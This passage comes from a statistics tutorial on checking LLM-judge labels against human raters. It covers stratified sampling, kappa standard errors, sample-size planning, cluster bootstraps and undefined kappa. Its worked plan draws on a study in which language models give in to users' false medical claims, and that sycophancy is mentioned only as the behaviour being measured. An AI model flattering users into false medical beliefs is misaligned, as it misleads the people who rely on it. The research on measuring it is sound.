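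The weights also have to be based on the label that the team used to draw the sample, here the early prompt's, even if the team later replaced it. Weighting by the final label would treat the 51 clear cases as typical of all the LLM's yeses.

### Hard cases and disputed cases

Difficult responses are the most useful ones for improving a rule, so teams often want to use their second labels on them. But a sample of only difficult responses provides little information about the whole collection. Suppose a fifth of responses are difficult, and raters agree on 70% of those and 98% of the rest. Overall agreement is then 92%, but the estimate from a sample of only difficult responses would be 70%. Weighting can't correct this, because the easy responses had no chance of being selected.

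Relabelling only disputed responses is even worse. On just the 12 disputed responses in the running example, the original raters' kappa would be −1. With a yes-or-no label, a third rater who sees only those 12 must agree with exactly one of the original raters on each. This settles the disputes but doesn't reveal shared mistakes, like those in Kasneci and Kasneci's audit.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) is a good example of how to choose responses for relabelling. Before the judge had labelled anything, the team chose a core sample of 105 responses that covered every prompt condition and subject area for each of five models. A separate challenge sample contained 45 unusual and hard-to-score responses, and the paper reports results for the two samples separately.

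Responses can be easy for a rater to judge even when the task is hard for the model under test. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tested whether models that change one fact in a manuscript also update the sentences that depend on it. Models often missed sentences with indirect wording, but two human raters had little trouble judging whether these had been updated. The raters' kappa was 0.93 on 30 indirectly worded sentences and 0.90 on all 52 sentences they both judged. The 0.93 is the relevant figure because the paper's main result concerns the indirectly worded sentences.

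Leaving out hard cases, by contrast, raises measured agreement. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.67 between an LLM judge and a human who relabelled 521 fields of bibliography entries, just below the benchmark of 0.70 that it cites. Kappa rises to 0.77 without the field for publication type, and to 0.84 without the field for the document's identifier as well. The higher figures help locate the problem, which is that the judge and the human had interpreted the rule for those two fields differently. Agreement on the full set is still below the benchmark, and the paper rightly reports that figure first.

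An Italian research agency, whose data Baccini and colleagues re-examined, compared peer reviewers' scores with scores calculated from citations and journal rankings. It left out the difficult cases, which were all the articles for which the calculation was inconclusive. In the first of its two experiments, that removed 1,602 of 9,199 articles. Weighted kappa was 0.34 on the remaining articles, and 0.23 if the inconclusive ones were included and earned no credit for agreement. Whether an inconclusive score should count against agreement is debatable, but readers need to know that about a sixth of the sample was missing.

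### Strata by model and condition

A study that compares models needs second labels for responses from every model. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) stratified its human check by subject area and user attribute but took all 198 responses from GPT-4o mini, so the check can't show whether the LLM judge was equally accurate on other models' answers. Small experimental conditions can also end up with too few second labels, since a condition that supplies 5% of the responses will contribute only about ten to a random sample of 200.

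Separate figures for each stratum can reveal weak spots if the strata are large enough. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write programs that scan code for bugs, had people check its LLM judge on six sets of 100 items. The pooled kappa is 0.85. Kappas calculated for each set from the published counts range from 0.76 to 0.86 and average 0.82. The pooled value is higher than this average because the sets differ widely in how often the judge answered yes. Even with 100 items in each set, the gap between the lowest and highest kappas could easily be due to chance.

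The share of the judge's yeses that a second rater confirms depends on how common the behaviour is, so comparing that share between models can mislead. Suppose the LLM judge from the earlier example has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 for two models that truly give in 4% and 12% of the time. A second rater who is always right would confirm 53% of the judge's yeses for the first model and 78% for the second. The first figure is lower only because the behaviour is rarer in that model, since the judge's error rates are identical for both. To compare the judge's accuracy, the team has to reweight the table within each model and then calculate sensitivity and specificity. The sensitivity estimates will be imprecise, because 100 of the judge's noes would contain only about one missed case for the first model and three for the second.

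### How much labelling stratification saves

In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues measured the savings on three collections of search results that people had already labelled for relevance. Three LLMs labelled the same results. The team then simulated a human check that added one label at a time and stopped when the 95% interval extended no more than 0.05 either side of the estimate.

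The saving of up to 85% is for estimating the average size of the LLM's errors, not kappa. On two of the collections, stratifying with one stratum for each relevance level saved 2% to 20% of the labels needed to estimate kappa. On the third, it required 34% to 59% more labels than random selection. The estimates there could also be off by more than the intended margin of 0.05. For the model Qwen3 30B, the stratified kappa averaged 0.13 when the true value was 0.21.

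Merlo and colleagues blame the lopsided strata in the third collection, where the LLMs had marked over 85% of results irrelevant. Labels for a rare behaviour are lopsided in the same way, so a team studying one can't count on large savings. The simulation also drew from each stratum in proportion to its size, which keeps positives as scarce as in a random sample. A design that draws extra positives could do better or worse.

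The study is also useful for choosing strata. The LLM's label was generally the best single predictor of whether it had made a mistake. The probability it assigned to that label, a common measure of a judge's confidence, was a weaker predictor, although combining the two helped a little. Merlo and colleagues didn't try confidence strata for kappa because they knew of no estimator that allowed them, but Baccini and colleagues had published a method that does in 2020.

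### Choosing by purpose

| Purpose | Responses to draw | Figures to report |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the labelling rules | Equal numbers of the first rater's yeses and noes, from every model and condition, plus a separate set of hard cases | The second rater's yes rate in each group |
| Estimating agreement in the whole collection | A random sample, or a stratified one with more noes than yeses | Kappa, weighted if the draw was stratified, with its interval |
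| Checking that error is equal across models | The first rater's yeses and noes from each model, at recorded rates | Weighted error rates for each model, if the second labels are trustworthy, or the weighted counts of who said yes |

A team testing its rules can use the unweighted counts, because it mainly wants to find the responses that raters read differently. If it also requires a minimum kappa on the balanced sample, it should fix the sampling design along with the threshold, since a kappa of 0.70 on a balanced sample is a different requirement from 0.70 on a random one.

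A team with more than one purpose can draw a random part and an enriched part, as Ashkinaze and colleagues did. The random part gives a corpus estimate that doesn't depend on weights, and the enriched part supplies positives for studying the rule. The team should shuffle the two together before the second rater sees them.

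## How many responses to relabel and how to compute the interval

The number of responses a team should relabel depends on how precisely it needs to know kappa, how common the behaviour is, and how many responses share a prompt. The calculation is simplest when every response comes from a different prompt, because the raters' labels for one response are then independent of their labels for another.

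### The standard error for independent responses

Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, replaced earlier formulas that they showed to be wrong. Write $p_{ij}$ for the share of responses that the first rater puts in category i and the second in category j, with $p_{i\cdot}$ and $p_{\cdot i}$ for each rater's overall use of category i. The variance of kappa, which is the square of its standard error, is then

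$$\text{Var}(\hat\kappa) = \frac{A + B - C}{n(1-p_e)^4}$$

$$A = \sum_i p_{ii}\left[(1-p_e) - (p_{i\cdot}+p_{\cdot i})(1-p_o)\right]^2$$

$$B = (1-p_o)^2 \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij}(p_{\cdot i}+p_{j\cdot})^2 \qquad C = (p_o p_e - 2p_e + p_o)^2$$

In the running example, A is 0.00403, B is 0.00022 and C is 0.00288. Dividing A + B − C by 200 × 0.1638⁴ gives a variance of 0.0095 and a standard error of 0.097.

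For a yes-or-no label that both raters use equally often, the formula shortens to

$$\text{Var}(\hat\kappa) = \frac{(1-\kappa)}{n}\left[(1-\kappa)(1-2\kappa) + \frac{\kappa(2-\kappa)}{2\pi(1-\pi)}\right]$$

where π is the prevalence, here 0.09. It gives the same 0.097. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.44 to 0.82. On the Landis and Koch scale, that covers everything from "moderate" to "almost perfect".

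To see where the uncertainty comes from, it helps to split kappa's sampling error into one contribution per response. With equal yes rates, the contribution is

$$u = \frac{(1-p_o) - d + 2(1-\kappa)(1-2\pi)(\bar{y}-\pi)}{2\pi(1-\pi)}$$

where d is 1 if the raters disagree and 0 if they agree, and ȳ is the share of the two labels that are yes. In the running example, u is 3.70 for a shared yes, −4.24 for a disagreement and only 0.04 for a shared no. Adding up the squares and dividing by n² recovers the variance:

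$$\frac{12 \times 3.70^2 + 12 \times 4.24^2 + 176 \times 0.04^2}{200^2} \approx 0.0095$$

The 176 responses that both raters marked no account for less than 0.1% of this, so the interval depends almost entirely on the 24 responses that at least one rater marked yes.

Positive agreement also needs an interval. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* gives one for a coefficient that radiologists can use when nobody counts the shared noes, and which is calculated the same way as positive agreement. The method uses the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the limits between 0 and 1. The running example has 12 shared yeses and 12 disagreements, so the variance on that scale is 1/12 + 1/12. Positive agreement is 0.67, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.82.

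### Planning for precision

A team that wants to estimate kappa can choose a half-width, the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval, and solve for n. With a half-width of 0.10 and the running example's kappa of 0.63, the short formula gives these numbers:

| Each rater's yes rate | Responses needed | Yeses from each rater |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 230 | 115 |
| 25% | 310 | 78 |
| 9% | 730 | 66 |
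| 5% | 1,270 | 63 |
| 2% | 3,090 | 62 |

For a rare behaviour, the number of yes labels needed hardly changes with prevalence. At this kappa, a team needs a little over 60 yes labels from each rater, regardless of how many responses the raters must label to reach that number.

The calculation requires a guess at kappa, which is what the team is relabelling responses to estimate. *Sample-Size Calculations for Cohen's Kappa* (Cantor, 1996) tabulates Q, the variance for a single response. The number of responses needed is Q divided by the square of the desired standard error. A team without a guess at kappa can use the largest Q for its raters' yes rates. If both raters say yes half the time, the largest Q is 1.00, and a half-width of 0.10 requires about 385 responses. If both say yes 10% of the time, it is 2.21, and the same half-width requires about 850.

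Some recent plans use a simpler standard error, the square root of $p_o(1-p_o)/[n(1-p_e)^2]$. Kazimierczak, Sultani and colleagues (2026), in *CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI*, used it to calculate that about 56 patients would give a half-width of 0.20. Fleiss and colleagues corrected this formula, but the correction makes little difference in planning. The simpler formula gives 0.062 instead of 0.054 in Fleiss and colleagues' numerical example, and 0.103 instead of 0.097 in the running example. The two formulas agree when both raters use each of the two labels half the time. The half-width is the bigger problem in the orthodontic study, because an interval of ±0.20 can span three of the Landis and Koch bands.

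Changing the coefficient makes a much larger difference. In *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer a planning method for text labels produced by language models, with a margin of 0.10 and 90% confidence. They use percent agreement, AC1 and the Brennan–Prediger coefficient because these were the only three for which they found sample-size methods in the psychometric literature. For a yes-or-no label, Brennan–Prediger is the same as PABAK. With the running example's raw agreement of 94%, about 87 responses would give PABAK a 95% half-width of 0.10. Each rater would say yes to about eight of them, far too few to learn whether the raters recognise the behaviour. Cantor's 1996 tables cover kappa, so a study that will report kappa need not be planned with another coefficient.

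### Planning to beat a threshold

A team with a kappa gate needs enough responses to show that kappa exceeds the threshold, which depends on how far above it the true value lies. If $\kappa_0$ is the threshold and $\kappa_1$ the value the team expects, Cantor's formula is

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{Q_0} + z_\beta\sqrt{Q_1}}{\kappa_1 - \kappa_0}\right)^2$$

Here $z_\alpha$ sets the risk of passing a label whose true kappa is only at the threshold, and $z_\beta$ sets the risk of failing a label whose true kappa is as high as expected. Power is one minus the second risk. The table compares the two kinds of plan using Cantor's values of Q, with a one-sided 5% risk for the tests.

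| Aim | Both raters say yes to 50% | Both raters say yes to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a kappa of 0.70 to within ±0.10 | 196 | 569 |
| Show kappa exceeds 0.60 when it is 0.80, power 80% | 83 | 239 |
| Show kappa exceeds 0.60 when it is 0.80, power 95% | 133 | 382 |
| Show kappa exceeds 0.60 when it is 0.70, power 80% | 368 | 1,058 |

The test needs few responses only if the raters' true kappa is well above the threshold. A team that guesses 0.80 may therefore relabel only 83 responses, and if the true kappa is 0.70, a decent label will often fail the test. A precision plan is less sensitive to the guess, and it produces a useful estimate whether or not kappa exceeds any particular threshold.

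Researchers can easily confuse an interval's width with its half-width. Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli (2024), in *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, give separate worked examples for testing a kappa and for estimating one. Testing 0.60 against an expected 0.70 takes 503 patients, more than Cantor's 368 mainly because their test is two-sided. Estimating a kappa of 0.70 with a "precision" of 0.05 takes 784. They define precision as the width of the interval, but 784 patients give an interval of ±0.05, which is 0.10 wide. An interval 0.05 wide would take about 3,135.

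### Several responses to one prompt

Most behavioural studies collect many responses to each prompt, from different models, under different conditions or as repeated samples. If a prompt contains a claim that is only half false, raters may disagree about every reply to it. Ten replies to that prompt then provide much less information about rater agreement than one reply to each of ten prompts.

The design effect puts a number on the loss. With m responses per prompt and a correlation of ρ between the contributions of two responses to the same prompt,

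$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The variance grows by this factor, so the standard error grows by its square root. For the running example's 200 responses, the standard error would be roughly:

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Standard error if ρ = 0.05 | Standard error if ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

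For a rare behaviour, ρ reflects the clustering of shared yeses as well as disagreements, because shared yeses also contribute heavily to kappa's variance. If most of the yeses come from a few prompts, ρ can be high even when the disagreements are scattered.

### A worked plan from a study of medical sycophancy

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) used a design effect to plan the human check in *Why LLMs Give In*, and published the arithmetic. They asked five open-weight models 500 medical questions while a simulated user made a false claim, varying the user's stated profession, the evidence cited, the timing of the claim and whether the model had the correct answer in its instructions. One of the five models, GPT-OSS-120B, judged all 1.2 million trials. The first author and a licensed physician then relabelled a sample. The plan was to test whether the average of the two human–judge kappas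 exceeded 0.60, assuming a true value of 0.80.

The sample was balanced so that the judge had called half the responses sycophantic, which fixes chance agreement at 0.5. A kappa of 0.60 then corresponds to raw agreement of 0.80, and the starting number is

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2 \, p_o(1-p_o)}{(\kappa_1-\kappa_0)^2(1-p_e)^2} = \frac{(1.645+1.645)^2 \times 0.80 \times 0.20}{0.20^2 \times 0.50^2} \approx 173$$

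The z values of 1.645 that reproduce 173 correspond to a one-sided 5% error rate and 95% power. Ping and colleagues attribute the formula to Cantor, whose version gives 133. Their formula uses the variance at a kappa of 0.60 in both places, which makes the plan somewhat cautious because kappa varies less from sample to sample when it is 0.80.

They then made two adjustments. The sample had 48 responses to each question, and they assumed a correlation of 0.05:

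$$1 + 47 \times 0.05 = 3.35$$

Averaging two human–judge kappas also reduces the variance. If the two kappas' errors have a correlation of 0.50, the factor is (1 + 0.50)/2 = 0.75. The result was

$$173 \times 3.35 \times 0.75 \approx 435$$

and they rounded up to a design with 480 responses.

The figure depends heavily on the assumed correlation of 0.05, for which the paper offers no evidence. At 0.20, the design effect would be 10.4 and the requirement about 1,350 responses. The correlation matters this much because the sample has so many responses per question. With three responses per question and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect would be only 1.1, and about 143 responses from 48 questions would be enough. Ping and colleagues had 500 questions, so they could have taken fewer responses from each of more questions and relabelled less than a third as many in total.

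Instead, all 480 responses came from ten questions. K questions never provide more information than K/ρ independent responses, however many responses to each are labelled. The plan needs the equivalent of about 130 independent responses. Ten questions can supply at most 200 if the correlation ρ is 0.05 and at most 50 if it is 0.20. The figure of 1,350 therefore assumes 28 questions with 48 responses each.

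There is reason to expect rater agreement to vary by question. In the full study, a question one standard deviation more prone to sycophancy than average had about 16 times the odds of a sycophantic reply when the user objected after the model's answer, and about 67 times the odds when the claim came with the question. These figures describe the models' behaviour, though, and rater agreement may vary less. But two of the ten questions in the human check had sycophancy rates below 1%, so there were too few sycophantic replies to fill some of their strata, and the final sample fell slightly short of 480.

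The check found a kappa of 0.866 between the judge and the human labels. The two humans had first reconciled their disagreements, so this is a single kappa rather than the statistic the plan was designed for. The factor of 0.75 therefore no longer applies, and Ping and colleagues' own formula would give 580 responses. The appendix also describes plans to report a bootstrap interval, a kappa for each human and the agreement between them, but the paper reports none of these for the sycophancy labels.

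A rough interval is still possible. With 480 balanced responses and a design effect of 3.35, the standard error is about 0.04, and the lower limit is near 0.77 after allowing for there being only ten questions. With a design effect of 10.4, the lower limit is near 0.70. In either case, agreement with the settled labels in this balanced sample is probably above 0.60.

Kappa across the whole study could be much lower, since the judge labelled only 4.65% of eligible replies sycophantic. A kappa of 0.866 in a balanced sample implies that the judge and the humans disagreed on about 6.7% of the responses. Reweighting to 4.65% would give a kappa of about 0.53 if those disagreements were split equally between the judge's yeses and noes, 0.92 if they were all among its yeses, and 0.38 if they were all among its noes. The paper doesn't give the four counts needed to calculate the reweighted kappa.

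### The cluster bootstrap

Once the labels exist, the team no longer has to guess ρ. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data and seeing how much the result changes. The clustered version, which Vanbelle (2017), in *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data*, uses alongside an analytic method, draws whole clusters. For a second-rater check it works like this:

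1. Count the prompts that appear in the relabelled sample. Call the number K.
2. Draw K prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. For each drawn prompt, take all its responses with both raters' labels and their sampling weights. If a prompt was drawn twice, include everything twice.
4. Add up the weighted counts in one pooled table and compute kappa from it.
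5. Repeat thousands of times. If a draw leaves kappa undefined, record that and keep a count.
6. Sort the kappas. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the limits of the 95% interval.

Some teams replace the plain percentiles with bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) limits, which shift the two percentiles to allow for bias and skew in the estimates. This often helps with kappa, whose distribution tends to be lopsided near 1. The team should report which limits it used, how many draws it took and how many were undefined.

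Resampling single responses makes the interval too narrow because it treats every reply to a prompt as fresh evidence. Suppose the running example's 200 responses came from 20 prompts with ten responses each, arranged like this:

| Prompt | Both yes | Only first yes | Only second yes | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
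| E | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 14 other prompts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| **Total** | **12** | **6** | **6** | **176** |

Kappa is still 0.63, but all the evidence that the raters can recognise the behaviour comes from prompts A and B. When the bootstrap draws whole prompts, about 12% of resamples, or (18/20)²⁰, contain neither prompt. Kappa in those resamples is zero or slightly negative, so the lower limit of the 95% interval is at or just below zero. When the bootstrap draws single responses, the chance of missing all 12 shared yeses is about four in a million, and the lower limit stays above 0.4. This arrangement is extreme, but it shows why a team should count the prompts that produced any yeses.

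If the team chose a set number of prompts from each subject area, it should resample prompts separately within each area. If it stratified responses by the first rater's yes and no labels, one prompt can have responses in both strata, and resampling each stratum separately would split up that prompt's responses. One reasonable solution is to resample whole prompts and then rescale the weights so that each stratum again represents its known number of responses. Baccini and colleagues describe another approach for weighted samples, which builds an artificial population from the sample and then repeats the original sampling procedure on it.

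Pooling the counts across prompts before computing kappa also matters. Vanbelle notes that researchers with clustered data often reduce each cluster to one label before computing agreement, which loses information and can bias the result. If each rater's label for a prompt is yes whenever they labelled any of its responses yes, the table above gives a kappa of 0.38. *Measuring health-related quality of life of care home residents*, a study protocol, instead describes a plan to calculate a kappa for each home and combine them. That can work for large homes with varied residents, but in the table above, kappa would be 1 for prompts A and B, 0 for C to F and undefined for the other 14.

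A team can use the same draws to test whether its judge agrees with a person less well than two people agree with each other. If the judge and both people labelled the same responses, the two kappas tend to rise and fall together from draw to draw. The team should then compute both kappas in every draw and take percentiles of their difference, because checking whether two separate intervals overlap ignores this correlation.

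### Which level to resample

The cluster should be the largest group of responses that share a source of agreement or disagreement. In Ping and colleagues' study, the cluster is the medical question, because every version of a question has the same correct answer and false claim. Treating each version as a separate cluster would give 48 times as many clusters and probably make the interval too narrow.

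Prompts and models are usually crossed, meaning every model answers every prompt. If the study makes claims only about the models it tested, the team can keep the models fixed and resample only the prompts, keeping every model's responses to each sampled prompt. This preserves the correlation between models that arises when the same prompt is difficult for several of them.

If the claim is about models in general, the choice of models is another source of uncertainty. The usual approximation adds the variance from resampling prompts to the variance from resampling models, then subtracts the variance from resampling prompt–model combinations, which the sum counts twice. With only five models, the estimate is very rough. It is generally better to limit the claim to the models tested and report kappa for each.

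The team can ignore prompts if it drew 200 responses at random from 2,000 and wants to know only what kappa would be if both raters labelled all 2,000. The ordinary standard error is then valid however the responses are clustered, because they were drawn without regard to prompt. It is slightly too large, because the sample already covers a tenth of the collection, and correcting for this reduces it from 0.097 to about 0.092. Baccini and colleagues treat the Italian research assessments this way, since the articles to be assessed were a definite, finite set. Most studies of language models are meant to support conclusions about prompts beyond the ones the researchers happened to write, so they need the clustered interval.

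### When there are few prompts

The cluster bootstrap estimates the variation between prompts from the prompts in the sample, and it tends to underestimate that variation when there are few of them. For a simple average of normally distributed cluster values, a nominal 95% interval of this kind contains the true value about 94% of the time with 40 clusters, 93% with 20, 90% with ten and 85% with five.

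Simulations on a different statistic agree well with these figures. *Nonparametric analysis of nonhomogeneous multistate processes with clustered observations* estimated how likely people in groups are to move between states over time. In the settings where ignoring the groups didn't bias the estimate itself, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value in only 84% to 91% of simulated samples, and increasing the number of groups from 20 to 80 didn't help. Cluster bootstrap intervals contained it in about 93% of samples with 20 groups and 94% with 40 or more.

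Statistical models sometimes work well with fewer clusters. In *The mixed model for repeated measures for cluster randomized trials*, intervals for a treatment effect with five clusters in each arm contained the true effect in 91.5% to 95.6% of simulations. But those outcomes were continuous, and every cluster contributed useful data. A good interval is harder to get for kappa when the behaviour is rare. In the invented table, only six of the 20 prompts had any output that a rater labelled yes, so the interval is closer in quality to one based on six clusters than to one based on 20.

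BCa limits don't solve the problem, because they estimate skew by leaving out one cluster at a time, and ten clusters provide little information about skew. A team with few prompts has better options.

It can use an analytic clustered variance, such as the one by Yang and Zhou that Vanbelle extends. The idea is to add up the contributions u within each prompt before squaring them:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{K}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\sum_{i \in k} u_i\Big)^2}$$

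In the invented table, the totals are about 22.4 for prompts A and B, −12.5 for C to F and 0.4 for each of the others. The standard error is 0.21, twice the ordinary one. The team should multiply it by a value from the t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom instead of by 1.96. That value is 2.09 for 20 prompts and 2.26 for ten. The interval here runs from 0.20 to above 1, a sign that the bell-curve approximation is failing and that the exact limits are unreliable.

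Leaving out each prompt in turn is easier to explain to readers. In the invented table, kappa falls to 0.47 without prompt A and rises to 0.70 without prompt C. This range shows how much the result depends on any single prompt, but it isn't a confidence interval, which would usually be wider.

With ten or twenty prompts, the team can also print the four counts for each prompt, as in the table above. If two prompts supplied every response that both raters labelled yes, the counts will show readers how weak the evidence is more clearly than any interval. Using more prompts is better than any of these options and usually takes no extra labelling time.

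### An interval that resamples pairs

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) reports a clustered interval for kappa in a study of whether a language model's internal activity reveals harmful requests. The labels apply to requests rather than responses, but the structure is similar. The study used 450 matched pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic, and all 900 requests were labelled manually. GPT-5.6 Sol then labelled each request in a separate conversation, without seeing the manual labels or the other request in the pair. Schwarz computed the interval with a bootstrap that resampled whole pairs rather than individual requests.

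On the 866 requests that the judge labelled harmful or harmless, kappa was 0.958, with a 95% interval from 0.939 to 0.975. The formula for independent responses gives almost the same interval, from about 0.939 to 0.977, so clustering made practically no difference here. The design effect can't exceed 2 with only two requests per cluster, and the judge's mistakes on the two halves of a pair seem to have been nearly unrelated.

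How doubtful cases were treated made a much larger difference. The judge labelled 29 requests uncertain, and another five calls were blocked. If these 34 are kept as a third category, kappa is 0.889 and the interval runs from 0.860 to 0.918, entirely below the interval that leaves them out. A bootstrap measures the uncertainty from sampling requests, so neither interval reflects the choice of whether to include these cases. Schwarz reports both results and describes the exercise as an automated check of the labels' sensitivity rather than a study of agreement between raters.

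### Uncertainty about the raters

All these intervals estimate how much kappa might change if the same two raters labelled other responses. They don't account for differences between pairs of raters, which can't be estimated from a single pair, however many responses that pair labels.

Suppose kappa varies between pairs of raters with a standard deviation of 0.08. Increasing the sample from 200 responses to 730 cuts the standard error of kappa for the pair in the running example from 0.10 to 0.05. If that kappa is used to predict what a new pair would achieve, the standard error falls only from 0.13 to 0.095, and it can never fall below 0.08. Past a certain point, the team would learn more by hiring new raters than by having the same pair label more responses.

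The factor of 0.75 in Ping and colleagues' plan accounts for averaging two kappas computed on the same responses. It doesn't account for variation among raters, because it treats the author and the physician as the only raters of interest. Two raters would in any case provide very little information about how much raters vary in general.

With several raters, a team can report kappa for every pair and look at the spread, although pairs that share a rater aren't independent. *Bayesian Joint Modeling of Interrater and Intrarater Reliability with Multilevel Data* (2024) models the probability that a given rater will say yes to a given case on a given occasion. This kind of model can separate differences between raters from a single rater's inconsistency, but it needs raters to label the same cases more than once, and enough raters to estimate how much they vary.

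Several raters can share the relabelling. A team that can collect 800 labels could have two people label the same 400 responses, or have eight people label 100 each, rotating the pairings so that every response still gets two labels. With eight raters, each pair shares too few responses for a precise kappa, but the pooled figure no longer depends on two people's habits. If the study will rely on a single rater for thousands of responses, that person should label part of the sample alongside several of the others.

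## When kappa cannot be estimated

Kappa can measure agreement only if both raters use both labels. When a behaviour is rare, one or both raters may answer no for every response in the sample. Kappa is then zero if only one rater did so and undefined if both did, and neither result shows whether the raters can recognise the behaviour.

A single label can separate these results from perfect agreement. In each row below, two raters have labelled 100 responses:

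| Both yes | Only first yes | Neither | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99 | 100% | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 99% | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% | Undefined |

### Undefined and forced to zero

If both raters say no to everything, observed agreement is 1. Chance agreement is also 1, because each rater's share of noes is 1:

$$p_e = 0 \times 0 + 1 \times 1 = 1 \qquad \kappa = \frac{1-1}{1-1} = \frac{0}{0}$$

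Jarmak stresses that kappa is undefined, not perfect, when both raters give every output the same label, because there is then no way to estimate agreement above chance. Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha are undefined in this case for the same reason.

If only the first rater says no to everything, kappa exists but can take only one value. Let q be the share of responses that the second rater marks no. The raters agree on exactly those responses, so observed agreement is q, and so is chance agreement:

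$$p_e = 0 \times (1-q) + 1 \times q = q \qquad \kappa = \frac{q-q}{1-q} = 0$$

If the first rater says no to every response, kappa is 0 whenever the raters agree on less than 100% of responses. This includes the case where they agree on 99% and the case where they never agree because the second rater says yes to everything.

The usual standard error can make the least informative kappa in a paper look like the most precise. When one rater gives every output the same label, A + B − C in Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt's formula is zero, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0. A bootstrap gives the same interval, because that rater's labels are also identical in every resample.

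### Two audits with a constant rater

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, audited how papers report comparisons of language models scored by an LLM judge. An automated coder recorded which details each paper disclosed, and a person coded 30 of the papers without seeing the automated answers. On whether a paper states how many test items it used, the two agreed for 26 of the 30 papers (86.7%). Anand calls kappa undefined for this field because the person said yes to every paper. But the automated coder must have said no to four, so kappa is 0.

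The counts are more useful than either description. In all four disagreements, the person found an item count and the automated coder did not. The person also answered yes more often on whether papers specify the judge's version (73%, against 53%). If the person was right about all four papers, the automated coder misses about 13% of the item counts that papers state. The audit's figure of 70.0% for papers that state a count would then be nearer 81%, assuming the coder never reports a count that isn't there. The check can't test that assumption, because the person found no paper without a count.

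The rater in Keough's panel who gave all 18 shared responses the same label poses a similar problem. Keough describes that pair's kappa as undefined and recorded as zero. Kappa is undefined only if the other rater also gave all 18 that label, which would mean the two agreed on every response. If the other rater gave any response a different label, the formula gives zero. Readers need the four counts to know which happened.

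Keough's two average kappas differ only in how they treat this pair. Leaving it out gives 0.58, which could overstate the panel's reliability if the constant rater was ignoring the responses. Counting it as zero gives 0.52, which could understate reliability if the 18 responses contained almost nothing to find. Reporting both averages, as Keough does, is better than choosing one.

### When one or two labels decide the result

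Kappa is also unstable when both raters use both labels but one label is rare. In Anand's audit, the human rater found that five of the 30 papers reported whether the evaluation had been repeated, and the automated coder found the same five and one more. Kappa is 0.89, and Anand says that this field validates almost perfectly. Kappa would have been 0.76 if the coder had missed one of those five papers, and 0.61 if it had missed two.

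The coder found all five such papers, but that result is compatible with it finding only 55% of them in the long run. Keough's comparison of the LLM judge with the human consensus includes slightly more positive cases, with nine sycophantic responses among 73. Its kappa is 0.78, with a bootstrap interval from 0.42 to 1.00.

### What the software returns

Most teams will see these cases in a program's output, and an automated check may act on that output before anyone looks at the table.

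According to its documentation, the *cohen_kappa_score* function in the Python library scikit-learn by default returns nan ("not a number") and issues a warning when kappa is undefined. Users can replace nan with any value from −1 to 1. The release notes for *Version 1.9* (2026) list this option as new.

The documentation gives "only one label in common" as a reason for an undefined result. That phrase could also describe a rater who always gives the same label paired with one who varies, but in the copy of the source on the code-hosting site GitVerse, the function returns 0.0 for that pair without a warning. It subtracts the ratio of observed to expected disagreement from 1, and that ratio is 1 when one rater is constant.

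Researchers often compute kappa in R with the kappa2 command from the irr package. *More on kappa*, a teaching worksheet, shows the command's output for five items that one rater scored 3 every time and the other scored 3 four times out of five. Agreement is 80% and kappa is 0, but the z score and p-value are NaN because the z score is kappa divided by its standard error, and both are zero. If both raters had scored every item 3, kappa itself would be 0/0, which R also evaluates as NaN.

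| Labels | scikit-learn 1.9 | R's irr |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters use the same single label | nan and a warning, or a value the user has chosen | NaN, by R's rules of arithmetic |
| One rater uses a single label, the other varies | 0.0, no warning | 0, with NaN for z and p |

According to R Documentation's *Cohen's Kappa and weighted Kappa for two raters*, kappa2 also drops every item that either rater left unlabelled. If the second rater skipped the only response marked yes, kappa becomes undefined.

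A missing kappa can pass or fail a threshold check depending on how someone wrote the check. In Python, `nan < 0.60` and `nan >= 0.60` are both false, so a script that halts when kappa is below 0.60 will carry on, and one that continues only when kappa is at least 0.60 will halt. R stops with an error in both cases, which is safer. When averaging, pandas skips missing values by default, so the "mean kappa" for a table of eight labels can be based on only seven.

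Replacing nan with 1 is the worst option, because the results then show perfect agreement on that label. Jarmak describes a similar error in a tool for annotating records of AI agents' work. The tool assigns a confidence of 1.0 to every label imported from an older file. A script should test for a constant rater before it computes kappa, and write "not estimable" in the results if it finds one.

### How often samples contain no positives

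If a behaviour occurs at a rate π, a random sample of n responses contains none of it with probability (1 − π)ⁿ:

| True rate | 50 responses | 100 responses | 200 responses | 500 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 78% | 61% | 37% | 8% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 13% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 36% | 13% | 2% | under 0.1% |
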